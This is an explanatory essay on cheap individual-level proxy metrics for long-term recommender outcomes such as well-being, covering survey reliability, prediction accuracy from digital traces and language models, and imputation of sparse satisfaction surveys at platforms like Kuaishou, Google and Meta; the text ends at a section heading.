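# Cheap individual-level proxy metrics for long-term recommender outcomes, and how accurate they must be

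## What are proxy metrics, and why measure each person?

A proxy metric is a quantity measured in place of a more important outcome that arrives too late or costs too much to measure. Doctors and statisticians call this a "surrogate". For example, researchers testing a heart drug may measure cholesterol after a few weeks instead of waiting to count cases of heart disease. Recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which videos, posts, songs or news stories each person sees, also use proxies, because they need a number to maximise soon after each recommendation. The long-term result their designers may want for a user, such as well-being in six months, is called the target outcome, and nobody can observe it that soon.

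Suppose a video service with ten million users wants its recommendations to leave people better off. Every three months, it asks 5,000 users to rate their well-being from 0 to 10. The answers bear directly on that goal, but they are a poor guide to what the service should play next, because only one user in 2,000 has answered and each answer covers a whole quarter. In that time, the user watched hundreds of videos, and many things besides the videos affected their well-being.

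### How a recommender picks items

Early recommenders relied on people to say what they liked. GroupLens, a 1990s filter for online discussion groups, collected ratings entered with a single keystroke, and Netflix collected star ratings. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts that designers turned to clicks, purchases and viewing time because it was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched.

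*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes how most large recommender systems work. Moderation first removes forbidden items. A fast filter then narrows the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model scores each candidate, typically with a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of various user responses, plus other signals such as the credibility of the source. A last step reorders the top of the list for variety.

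Suppose the video service scores each item as the probability of a click plus four times the probability that the user finishes it. A sensational clip with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05 scores 0.7, and a documentary with 0.3 and 0.2 scores 1.1. The service ranks the documentary first, although it would have ranked the clip first on clicks alone. Engineers often judge the predictions behind such a score by their AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case (a video the user finished) above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

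Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour during normal use that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. By that definition, every engagement signal is a proxy for value.

### One choice or a sequence

A recommender's policy is the rule it uses to pick items, given its data about the user. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. Two families of methods use the reward to train the policy, and they differ in their assumptions about time.

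A bandit algorithm makes one choice, observes the reward for that choice only, and adjusts. It has to try items whose rewards are uncertain, since it learns nothing about items it never shows. A contextual bandit also uses the user's features, but it still treats each decision as separate.

Full reinforcement learning adds a state, which describes the user's current situation and can change with each recommendation. *RecoMind* (2025) gives the standard formulation, in which the system looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later steps. Suppose a clip earns a reward of 1.0 tonight and leaves the user in a state worth 0.2 tomorrow, while the first episode of a series earns 0.7 tonight and leaves the user in a state worth 0.8. With γ at 0.9, the clip is worth 1.18 and the episode 1.42,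 so a reinforcement learner recommends the episode even though a bandit trained on tonight's reward would recommend the clip.

"Long-term" can refer to planning over a sequence or to aiming at an outcome that takes a long time to appear. *RecoMind* plans over a sequence, but only within one session, and its goal is engagement. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) uses a bandit at Spotify that does not plan over a user's future, but its reward takes 60 days to arrive in full. Optimizing for well-being might require both kinds of long-term approach. Stray and colleagues note that users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in a recommender, so a system that planned for the result would have to plan months ahead.

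### Averages and individuals

Companies test a change to a recommender with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare the groups. The difference between the group averages estimates the average treatment effect, which is how much the new version changes a metric on average across the population. *Leveraging covariate adjustments at scale in online A/B testing* (2023) points out that nobody experiences both versions, so the effect on any single user cannot be observed. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) notes that a positive average effect does not show whether or how a particular person would react.

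A company's north star is the metric by which it finally judges its product. This is often retention, meaning whether or how often users come back. A subscription service can see who stayed at the end of a test. But *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026), written from inside Netflix, reports that the vast majority of product changes, including changes to recommendation algorithms, affect retention so little that only very large experiments can detect the difference. Teams therefore decide many tests using engagement metrics that respond faster.

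Stray and colleagues make the case for measuring each person under "Long-term outcomes", in the list of open problems at the end of their paper. They observe that most recommenders optimise only for immediate responses. Product teams manage longer-term outcomes, usually purchases, subscriptions or retention, by monitoring richer feedback and adjusting the algorithm by hand. They could manage for well-being in the same way. But human managers will always rely on aggregates, whereas an algorithm can personalise, and so might better serve individuals and subgroups. Reinforcement learning may make this possible, they write, but it may also depend on having "cheap and accurate individual-level proxy metrics" for whichever outcomes matter. The journal version (Stray et al., 2024) includes the same sentence, with both uses of "may".

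Suppose a new feed on the video service raises well-being by 0.3 points for 60% of users and lowers it by 0.2 points for the other 40%. The team sees an average gain of 0.10 in the A/B test and launches the feed for everyone. If the team could tell which users would benefit, it could give the new feed only to them, for an average gain of 0.18 across all users, and nobody would be worse off. Personal proxies therefore help only if people respond differently and the available data can reveal those differences.

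In the next item on the same list, Stray and colleagues say that in many cases it will be impossible to know what a platform has done to one individual, because no one can observe that person's life without the platform. Researchers must therefore validate a proxy for individuals indirectly, using experiments on groups of similar users or many repeated choices by the same user. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, still describe the wider problem of measuring and optimising recommenders for long-term well-being as an open challenge.

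### What "cheap" has to cover

The main problem with measuring long-term outcomes directly is delay, and money is a small part of it. A recommender that waits three months for each result can correct itself only four times a year, while its catalogue changes daily. Zhang and colleagues face this problem with new podcasts, which are no longer new by the time their 60-day results are complete.

Labels are also rare. A label here is a true answer about the target outcome, linked to a known user. Platforms survey a very small fraction of their users, and they have many orders of magnitude more behavioural records than survey answers.

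The labels that do exist are noisy. Their standard deviation, which is their typical distance from the average, might be 2 points on the video service's scale. Chou gives the textbook formula for the number of users each group needs: (z + 0.84)² × 2ω / τ², where ω is the squared standard deviation, τ the effect to detect, and z the threshold for significance, here 1.645. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05 points, the service needs about 19,800 answers in each group. It has 2,500, enough to detect shifts of about 0.14 points. A good proxy has higher sensitivity, meaning that its true movements are large compared with its measurement noise. The values Chou chose for simulations of a realistic programme of tests imply that detecting an effect of typical size takes 64 times as many users with the north star as with the proxy.

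Noise is a bigger problem when measuring one person, because it can't be averaged out across many people. If a quarter of the variation in the service's answers comes from passing mood and careless clicking, the measure has a reliability of 0.75, and a single user's drop from 7 to 6 may be only noise.

Surveying users more often would help, but it would also burden them. Partnership on AI reports that too many surveys make people less likely to answer later ones, and that some kinds of people answer more readily than others, which skews the sample. It suggests paying a panel to answer a question daily, so that reinforcement learning could search for whatever improves the answers. Passive data collection doesn't require people to answer questions, but Stray and colleagues consider the mass collection of behavioural data a serious privacy concern. A proxy for well-being needs especially intimate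 inferences. For example, a system that could tell from viewing habits that someone was becoming depressed would hold information that the person may never have told anyone.

Last, somebody has to establish that the proxy works. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) estimate in *What are you optimizing for?* that doing the user research and creating the metrics, data sets and trained models takes months if not years. The service does this work once and can use the proxy for every later recommendation, provided that the proxy stays valid. It may stop being valid when circumstances change. According to Partnership on AI, a number of machine learning models stopped working when COVID changed how people lived.

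### Three ways to be accurate

Agreement between a proxy and an outcome is usually measured by their correlation, which runs from −1 (one falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (both rise together in a straight line). A correlation means little unless we know whether it was calculated across people, across moments in one person's life, or across experiments. Here are three invented users of the video service, with weekly viewing hours as the proxy.

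| User | Hours, first quarter | Well-being, first quarter | Hours, second quarter | Well-being, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Ben | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Cleo | 10 | 7.5 | 12 | 6.5 |

Ana averages 3 hours of viewing and a well-being score of 5, Ben 7 hours and 6, and Cleo 11 hours and 7. The correlation across people is therefore perfect and positive, perhaps because people with more free time are happier. Within each person it is perfect and negative, because all three feel worse in the quarter when they watch more. An analyst who compared users would conclude that viewing time tracks well-being closely, and a policy that maximised viewing time might then make all three worse off.

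The same kind of reversal occurs in real data. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* cites a familiar example in which faster people tend to be more accurate, but any one person makes more mistakes when hurrying. *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions* found that people reported more loss of interest in things when they used fewer apps than they usually did. People who habitually used fewer apps than others reported less loss of interest, but this difference was not statistically significant.

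Even the within-person correlation can mislead a recommender. Ana may have watched more because she was ill, in which case the illness explains both her viewing and her well-being, and a different feed would have changed neither. To choose for Ana, the service needs to know how the proxy and her well-being would each respond to the options it could show her. That is also a within-person correlation, but across options instead of over time, and records of her past quarters don't measure it directly.

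Experiments deal with the illness problem because chance decides who gets which version. Suppose the service has run three tests and knows their true average effects. Autoplay increased viewing time by 0.6 hours and lowered well-being by 0.02 points. Better search increased viewing time by 0.3 hours and raised well-being by 0.08 points. A reminder to take a break reduced viewing time by 0.3 hours and did not change well-being. Across the three experiments, the correlation between the effects on viewing time and the effects on well-being is exactly zero. Viewing time would therefore not help this service decide which changes to launch, even if it accurately distinguished happy users from unhappy ones.

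Analysts don't know the true effects, and noise in their estimates distorts the correlation. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) shows that they can still recover the relation between true effects if they pool enough past tests, even when each test is too noisy to be very informative on its own. A high correlation supports decisions about a whole population, but it doesn't show whether the proxy picks the right feed for Ana, because each experiment contributes only an average.

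### Satisfaction, retention and well-being

A proxy is also accurate only about some particular outcome, and the literature on recommenders moves among three of them with little warning.

Satisfaction with an item is a judgement about one recommendation. Facebook has asked users whether single posts were "worth their time", and YouTube asks people to evaluate videos it recommended earlier. Retention is a behaviour, which a company can measure from its own records without surveying users. Well-being concerns a person's whole life, and the platform is a small part of that. Psychologists measure it with scales such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, in which people rate how much they agree with statements like "The conditions of my life are excellent".

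A user can do well on any of these and badly on the others. A user of the video service may enjoy every film, run out of films and cancel. Another may return each night, rate the clips highly and sleep badly for months. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) frames the underlying question as whether a recommender should optimise for what users choose or for what makes them better off, and traces it to welfare economics.

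Industrial work on "long-term value" mostly concerns retention and engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a Pinterest system that approximates the long-term value of a recommendation with rewards built from near-term behaviour, such as later saves and long clicks in the same session. These rewards may well be a sound proxy for continued use, but Denton and colleagues object to treating continued use as a measure of benefit. They argue that retention-driven metrics often fail to address harms such as addiction or weakened relationships, and can make them worse. If the video service adopted a proxy that another company had validated against retention, it would still have to use its own quarterly answers to check whether that proxy was related to well-being.

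## How well do cheap data reveal one person's well-being?

The video service would judge any proxy for well-being against its quarterly survey answers. Those answers depend on what the survey asks and on how people happen to feel that day, so even a good proxy can match them poorly.

### What the surveys measure

Psychologists commonly divide subjective well-being into satisfaction with life and affect (the balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings). The five-item Satisfaction with Life Scale lets respondents decide which parts of life to count. The WHO-5, a five-item World Health Organization index, asks about good feelings over the past 14 days and is also used to screen for depression. People can score well on one measure and badly on another. *Predicting subjective well-being in a high-risk sample* (Panicheva, Mararitsa and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that almost half of the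 people who called themselves completely satisfied also reported significant symptoms of anxiety and distress.

Researchers measure momentary mood with experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people at random times several times a day to report how they currently feel. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2017) explain in *Building a profile of subjective well-being for social media users* that people looking back tend to overweight the most intense and the final moments of an experience. Frequent prompts reduce that distortion, but they demand so much of participants that long studies are very hard to run.

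Researchers can estimate reliability, the share of variation that isn't noise, by asking the same people the same questions twice. Scores on the Satisfaction with Life Scale correlate at 0.84 when the two surveys are weeks or a couple of months apart, and at 0.54 when they are four years apart. Panicheva and colleagues attribute the drop from 0.84 to 0.54 to real changes in people's lives, and the 0.16 gap between the short-term correlation and a perfect one to passing mood. A retest correlation is therefore a fair estimate of reliability only when the surveys are close together.

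A platform would rather ask one question than five, but a single question gives a noisier measure. *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* found that scores on the full five-item scale correlated at 0.66 across six years, and that the correlation was lower for every item alone. *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change* cites an average reliability of 0.72 for single questions about life satisfaction, which Lucas and Donnellan estimated from four large national studies. Affect is less stable. Chen and colleagues report retest correlations of 0.54 to 0.68 for a standard mood questionnaire.

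### The ceiling on a correlation

Suppose that each survey answer is the person's true level plus a random error, and that each proxy reading is too. A correlation is the covariance of two measures (how far they move together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. Random errors leave the covariance alone, because they don't move with anything. But they widen the spread of both measures, so the correlation shrinks:

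observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of survey)

A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the highest correlation we can expect to observe between a proxy and a survey is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The video service's survey has a reliability of 0.75. If a proxy has a reliability of 0.60, the maximum is √0.45, or 0.67, even if the proxy and the survey measure exactly the same thing. A proxy with no noise could reach √0.75, or 0.87.

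The formula can also correct an observed correlation for errors in the survey. If a noise-free proxy correlates at 0.33 with the service's survey, it correlates at 0.33 / 0.87, or 0.38, with users' true well-being. The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If someone posts a gloomy message and fills in the survey during the same bad afternoon, the shared mood raises the observed correlation, and the proxy seems to track lasting well-being better than it does.

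### Posts, likes and app logs

Chen and colleagues made a typical prediction from "digital traces", the records people leave when they use online services. They studied 2,612 Facebook users who had completed the Satisfaction with Life Scale and posted at least 30 status updates. For each user, they counted positive and negative words, words in 66 psychological categories, and words belonging to 2,000 topics that an algorithm had found in other people's posts. They discarded the uninformative counts and trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 1,873 of the users. For the other 739, predicted and reported life satisfaction correlated at 0.36.

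Facebook Likes predicted well-being less accurately. According to Panicheva and colleagues, Kosinski and co-authors used the pages that 2,340 people had liked and reached a correlation of 0.17. The scale's retest correlation in that study was 0.44. If measurement noise alone kept that figure below 1, the highest correlation the Likes could be expected to reach was 0.66, far above 0.17.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found typical figures close to Chen's. *Predicting Individual Characteristics from Digital Traces on Social Media* (Settanni, Azucar and Marengo, 2018) found an average of 0.37 over nine studies, some of which predicted distress or depression instead of life satisfaction. *The value of social media language for the assessment of wellbeing* (Sametoglu, Pelt and colleagues, 2024) pooled 18 studies of social media text, mostly from Twitter and in English.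 It found 0.33 for individuals, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40, and 0.54 for regions.

Well-being is probably easier to estimate for regions than for individuals because averaging cancels much of the noise in both the posts and the surveys. Regions also differ in income and health, which affect both what people write and how satisfied they are. Neither advantage applies when a recommender is choosing for one person, such as Ana.

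The table restates these correlations in plainer terms. It compares the typical error with the error from guessing the average for everybody. The last column gives the chance that the proxy correctly ranks two randomly chosen people (or regions, in the third row) by score. This chance equals 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π if both measures follow a bell curve.

| Correlation (r) | Example | Variance explained (r²) | Reduction in typical error | Pairs ranked correctly |
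|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | Facebook Likes | 3% | 1% | 55% |
| 0.33 | Social media text, individuals | 11% | 6% | 61% |
| 0.54 | Social media text, regions | 29% | 16% | 68% |
| 0.87 | Ceiling for the video service's survey | 75% | 50% | 83% |

With a correlation of 0.33, the service's typical error in guessing a user's well-being would fall from 2 points to about 1.9. The proxy would rank about 61% of pairs of users correctly, compared with 50% by chance. That may be enough to compare large groups, but it is a very weak measure of one person's well-being.

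Some published figures are higher but deserve less trust. Panicheva and colleagues note that two studies of app use report correlations of up to 0.66 without mentioning cross-validation, which means testing a model on data it was not trained on. A flexible model can fit the quirks of its own sample and then predict poorly for new people.

Even the modest correlations may come mostly from demographics rather than from what people do online. Bonner, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness*, predicted the survey scores of 2,644 American Facebook users from their posts. Their best models reached correlations of 0.27 for happiness and 0.29 for a sense of meaning. But age, gender, income and education alone gave 0.23 and 0.26, and adding the text to these did not improve either prediction significantly. This is a worse problem for a recommender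 than a low correlation, because a user's education is the same whichever video the service plays next, so a proxy that mostly infers education can't help it choose.

### What language models add

The methods above count words. Newer models represent the meaning of whole passages, and can do far better when the passage is about how someone feels. *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures* (Kjell, Sikström and colleagues, 2022) used transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict people's rating-scale scores from their written responses. The predictions came close to the limit set by the scales' own reliability. For life satisfaction the correlation was 0.74, which would rank about 77% of pairs of people correctly. However, these people were responding to a researcher's questions about their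 well-being, so the method improves how a survey is read but still requires one.

Language models have done less well when given only facts about a person. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on about 64,000 people in 64 countries. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, predicted each person's life satisfaction from their income bracket, health, marital status, trust in institutions and other survey answers (set-up described in the preprint, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, 2025). The models reproduced some broad patterns, but they were less accurate than traditional statistical models and made their largest errors in countries that are poorly represented in data.

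Those models were small. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) repeated the exercise in September 2026 with six newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 93,901 profiles. The models largely preserved the differences between socioeconomic groups, but their predictions varied much less from person to person than the real answers did. Some compression is normal, because the best predictions from limited information stay near the average. For example, the best possible linear prediction with a correlation of 0.33 has only a third of the spread of the true scores. Compression alone doesn't change how people rank, but a system that used these predictions without correcting them would underestimate how badly off its unhappiest users are.

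None of these tests gave a model a person's viewing history. Language models are clearly better than earlier methods at interpreting what people write about their feelings, but no one has yet shown that they are much better at inferring well-being from clicks and viewing times.

### From one day to the next

The evidence so far concerns differences between people, but a reward has to measure change within one person. In a Dutch study of teenagers' daily diaries, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025) found that 39% of the variation in daily happiness was between teenagers. The other 61% was day-to-day change within each teenager, plus measurement error. A proxy that measured only how cheerful each teenager generally was would miss all of that day-to-day change.

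Langener, Bringmann and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Mood Based on the Social Context*, tried to predict students' moods. For 28 days, students rated their mood five times a day and reported their conversations, while an app logged their location, calls and phone use. The team then trained a separate model for each of the 11 students with enough data, predicting later moods from earlier records. The average R², the share of variation explained, was 0.06 for both pleasant and unpleasant mood. For some students it was negative, meaning that the model did worse than always guessing the student's average. Even 0.06 overstates the accuracy, because the team tried 36 combinations of data and settings for each student and reported the best.

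DeMasi, Feygin and colleagues (2017) also built personal models of well-being, using activity and sleep estimated from the motion sensors in 53 undergraduates' phones. The models beat simple guesses by a statistically significant but modest margin. The paper, *Well-Being Tracking via Smartphone-Measured Activity and Sleep*, also describes an earlier study that reported predicting mood well from phone logs, and a failed attempt to reproduce that result, in which elaborate models did no better than guessing. A person's usual mood is a good guess on most days, so a model can be accurate without detecting any change.

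*Using Smartphone Sensor Paradata and Personalized Machine Learning Models* (Hart, Reis and colleagues, 2022) reports a more encouraging mean R² of 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The team recorded how 158 employees moved and tilted their phones while filling in questionnaires, trained a model for each person on 13 mornings, and tested it on the last five. But the squared correlation between two unrelated series of only five numbers averages 0.25, so if the team calculated R² that way for each state, much of the 0.31 could be due to chance. The method also works only while someone is answering questions.

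Language models have done best here too, again with text written for the purpose. In *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees*, Hayashi, Ito and colleagues (2026) asked Japanese office workers to write about three lines in a diary at the end of each workday and rate their happiness from 0 to 10. A small language model then estimated each day's happiness from the entry, without having seen any of the ratings. Within individuals, its estimates correlated with the ratings at 0.57 on average, with a range from −0.05 to 0.81. Phone sensors have achieved only much weaker correlations in comparable tests. However, the study had only 11 workers, and one of them rated every day an 8, so there was no variation to predict. Several stopped writing before the six months were over.

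### People who feel better and people who feel worse

Tracking Ana's mood would still not show how the service's videos affect her. The closest evidence comes from studies that estimate the effect of social media on each person separately.

In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues sent surveys to 63 Dutch 14- and 15-year-olds six times a day for a week. On average, the teenagers felt no better or worse when they had just been browsing passively (looking at content without exchanging messages), but 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse, and 44% showed little or no difference.

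Five years later, Van der Wal and colleagues found a very different balance among 479 adolescents, who filled in 44,211 diaries over 100 days. On days when they spent more time on social media, 64.3% were less happy, 11.3% were happier, and 24.4% showed no real difference. The paper cites an earlier three-week study that found a negative association for 28% of participants and a positive one for 26%.

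The two studies measured social media use differently and covered different platforms, so their results don't show that social media turned harmful in the time between them. The first study compared moments with and without passive browsing in the previous hour, and the later one compared whole days by total time spent. In the 100-day study, time on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram was associated with lower happiness on average, time on Snapchat with slightly higher happiness, and time on WhatsApp with neither.

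Noise also affects the percentages, so the evidence for any particular split is weaker than the evidence that people differ. The teenagers in the first study gave about 34 usable answers each. A correlation based on 34 answers has a standard error of about 0.17, which is larger than the study's cut-off of 0.10 for calling someone better or worse off. Both teams used multilevel models, which make such estimates more stable by pulling each person's towards the group average. In the 100-day study, the average effect was −0.08, already past the cut-off of −0.05, so this pull may have put some teenagers whose own data were inconclusive into the negative group.

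These estimates also don't come from an experiment. The adolescents reported their social media use and happiness on the same evening, so a bad day may have led to more scrolling. The statistical model adjusted for the previous day's happiness, but that adjustment doesn't rule this out.

A recommender would also need social media's effect on each person to last long enough to be useful. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024), in *Changing or stable*, ran the same kind of study twice, six months apart, with 297 adolescents. The correlation between the two periods was 0.73 for their average happiness but only 0.11 for the effect of social media on their happiness, and 51% moved between the positive, negative and neutral effect groups. A system that had learned in November which adolescents benefited could have predicted little about who would benefit in June.

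That result is less decisive than it looks, because the first COVID lockdown fell between the two periods and the team measured social media use slightly differently the second time. More importantly, measurement error limits the correlation here too. If each teenager's estimated effect has a reliability of 0.3, an observed correlation of 0.11 implies a true one of 0.37. So either the effects change within months, or three weeks of intensive questioning is too little to measure them. Either would be a problem for a service that asks each user far less.

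All of these participants were Dutch adolescents, and adults may respond differently. The studies also compared more time on a platform with less, whereas a recommender decides what people see while they are there. A teenager who feels worse after an hour on YouTube might feel better after an hour of different videos, but none of these studies tested that.

### The same behaviour with opposite meanings

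Docherty and Biega (2022) argue in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* that behavioural proxies have a more fundamental problem than noise, because the same pattern of engagement can accompany rising well-being in one user and falling well-being in another. For example, two users of the video service may both start watching until 2 a.m. One has finished her exams and is enjoying a series with a friend, while the other can't sleep and is avoiding thoughts of work. Their logs are identical, and more of the same data would not distinguish the two users.

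To test the idea, Docherty and Biega took eight questions from a well-known questionnaire on internet addiction and worked out how each problem would appear in a platform's engagement metrics. They expected only two to be recognisable: needing more and more time online to feel satisfied, and repeatedly failing to cut down. Engagement metrics don't show whether someone has lied to their family about their use or put a job at risk. They also don't show whether a user stayed longer than intended, because they don't record intentions. Even a pattern that looks like a failed attempt to quit may come from a long trip with poor internet access.

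They add that calling any behaviour good or bad for someone requires a view of what well-being is, and that such views differ between cultures. Collecting more data does not settle that disagreement. A company that targets life satisfaction has adopted one of these views and should say that it has.

Asking users just one question about whether the evening's viewing was what they had planned would distinguish the two people watching at 2 a.m. In research on phone data, Langener and colleagues similarly suggest that passive data may need to be combined with self-reports to predict well, and Hart and colleagues propose using sensors to shorten questionnaires or rotate their topics.

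A rough calculation can assume that behaviour correlates at 0.33 with the service's survey, that the survey's reliability is 0.75, and that the errors in the two measures are independent. When a user answers the survey, the answer alone then captures 75% of the true variation in well-being across users, and adding behaviour raises this to 76%. When a user doesn't answer, behaviour captures about 15%. Behaviour therefore adds almost nothing to a survey answer, but it is useful for the many users and days without one.

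This reply only partly answers the objection. A model trained on the answers can learn that late viewing is a bad sign for some kinds of user, but it can't distinguish between people whose recorded behaviour is identical. Docherty and Biega also decline to endorse intimate surveys, which they consider an invasive form of data collection. Asking about one evening's viewing is less intrusive than asking about someone's life, but it also reveals less about their well-being.

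## How can a few survey answers score every recommendation?

Platforms usually ask a single question about a single video or post, such as whether the user was satisfied with it. The answers measure satisfaction with that item, which may or may not track well-being. But each answer concerns one recommendation to one user, so a recommender can use it to learn which items to show. The main difficulty is that very few users answer.

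### One answer per 10,000 views

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the options Satisfied, Dissatisfied and Uncertain. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of video views and that users answer fewer than 2% of the questionnaires they see, which works out to fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, someone who watched 30 videos a day would answer about once a year at most.

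Google also gets few survey answers. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a response rate of about 2%, and only one survey answer for thousands of engagement records. Small services do no better. POPROX, an academic platform that emails personalised news to volunteers, sends them one short survey a week, with a single question for each aspect of their experience. Even so, Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) report very low engagement with the surveys in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, and are considering paying people to complete them.

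Survey answers contain information that behaviour lacks. Christakopoulou and colleagues examined more than two million recommendations that users had rated from one to five stars. Users had typically finished more of the items they rated highly, but items finished to the same extent received very different ratings. Surveys also reach a broader group of people. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) point out in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that a small minority of users often accounts for most likes and comments, whereas a platform can survey a random sample.

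Which views the survey samples depends on when the question appears. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of a video, so that the answer reflects real viewing. It therefore gets no direct answers about videos that people swipe away at once. Meta has run surveys that can appear after any recommended video, including a skipped one.

### Filling in the missing answers

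An imputation model predicts the answer a user would have given about an item if the platform had asked. The platform trains the model on the survey answers it has, then applies it to every user and item. In principle, this is the same as predicting whether someone will click or share. Cunningham and colleagues drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, and staff from five of them said they were already using surveys about single items.

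Most people answer too rarely for the model to learn their standards from their own answers. In effect, it predicts a user's rating from how people with similar histories rated similar items. The proxy is individual-level in the sense that each combination of user and item gets its own score, but the two people watching at 2 a.m. would still receive the same score for the same video.

Christakopoulou and colleagues built their model into a reinforcement learning recommender. The network summarises the user's history and context, such as the time of day, as a list of numbers, and represents each item as another list. It learns both lists from the plentiful records of behaviour. Two branches, or "heads", then use these lists. The policy head chooses recommendations, and the satisfaction head predicts the probability that the user would give an item four or five stars. The satisfaction head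 can learn from so few survey answers only because the lists already describe users and items. The team prevents the survey answers from changing the lists, so that training on sparse data can't disrupt the policy.

Most of the answers are favourable, so a model could do quite well by predicting that everyone likes everything. To prevent this, the team gives unfavourable answers more weight in training. Weights of three to five worked best, and much larger ones made the predictions less accurate.

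Weighting distorts the predicted probabilities, however, so the video service has to correct, or calibrate, them. Suppose 80% of its survey answers are favourable and it gives each unfavourable answer a weight of four. The model then trains as if the two kinds were equally common, and gives a typical video a 0.5 probability of a favourable answer instead of 0.8. The service can correct this by multiplying the predicted odds by four, which turns odds of 1 to 1 into 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8.

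Calibration matters because the reward depends on the size of the probability as well as on the order of the items:

reward = engagement × predicted satisfaction, if predicted satisfaction is above 0.75; otherwise 0

Suppose a user watches a sensational clip for 10 minutes and a documentary for 6, and the model predicts satisfaction probabilities of 0.70 and 0.90. Multiplying time by probability alone gives rewards of 7.0 and 5.4, so the policy would still learn to prefer the clip. With the threshold, the clip's reward falls to 0 and the documentary's stays at 5.4. In live tests, Christakopoulou and colleagues found that multiplying by the probability reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement until they added the threshold.

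The threshold could keep the policy from learning much about which videos best suit users who rarely give high ratings. In the experiments, the user's history and context predicted the ratings as well as the item's features did, which suggests that some kinds of user rate more generously than others. If the model predicts that someone will rarely give four stars, nearly everything that person watches may fall below 0.75.

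The team A/B tested the system for more than a month against a version that rewarded engagement alone. The test changed only one of several components that propose items, and a separate ranker still chose the final list. Satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%, both statistically significant.

Those headline figures are partly predictions. Survey answers were too sparse to serve as the main measure, so the team used another model to estimate satisfaction with each item and combined its estimates with observed engagement. That model had a different design and different inputs from the one used in the reward, but two models that predict survey answers can make the same mistakes. The team suspects that predicting "satisfied or not" worked better than predicting the exact star rating because it was closer to how the measuring model was trained.

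Other results from the test make it less likely that only the satisfaction model's predicted scores improved. Actual five-star answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%, although the paper gives no margin of error for either. Likes rose by 0.53% and dismissals fell by 3.03%, and the satisfaction model was not trained on either. The improvement in satisfaction with items therefore seems real but small.

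### How accurate the predictions are

Few companies publish the accuracy of their imputation models. One platform at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, and said that better results were possible in some cases. A model with a correlation of 0.2 would rank only about 56% of pairs correctly. Noise in the answers lowers the correlation somewhat, but even if a single answer has a reliability of only 0.5, the correlation between the predictions and people's true opinions would be just 0.28.

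Meta has published better figures for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. It asks randomly chosen users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just saw matches their interests, and collects thousands of answers a day. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small model that uses the main ranking system's existing predictions, such as the probability of a like, to estimate the probability that the user would report a good match. Training this small model requires far fewer answers than training a whole recommender.

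The model replaced a hand-written rule for guessing people's interests. Precision, the share of predicted matches that users confirmed, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that were correct, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Together with the published recall (the share of true matches that each method found), these figures imply that about 39% of the answers counted as a match. Always predicting "no match" would thus have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The correlation between the yes-or-no predictions and answers rose from about 0.14 to 0.41.

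The new model is much better than the old rule. More than a third of the matches it predicts are wrong, but it was accurate enough to improve the feed on average. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

An average can hide large differences in accuracy. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the same model worked better for some users and subjects, such as cats or politics, than for others. A company has to measure accuracy separately for each user group and subject to find where its model is weakest, and it can then collect extra answers there.

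### Keeping rare answers from being swamped

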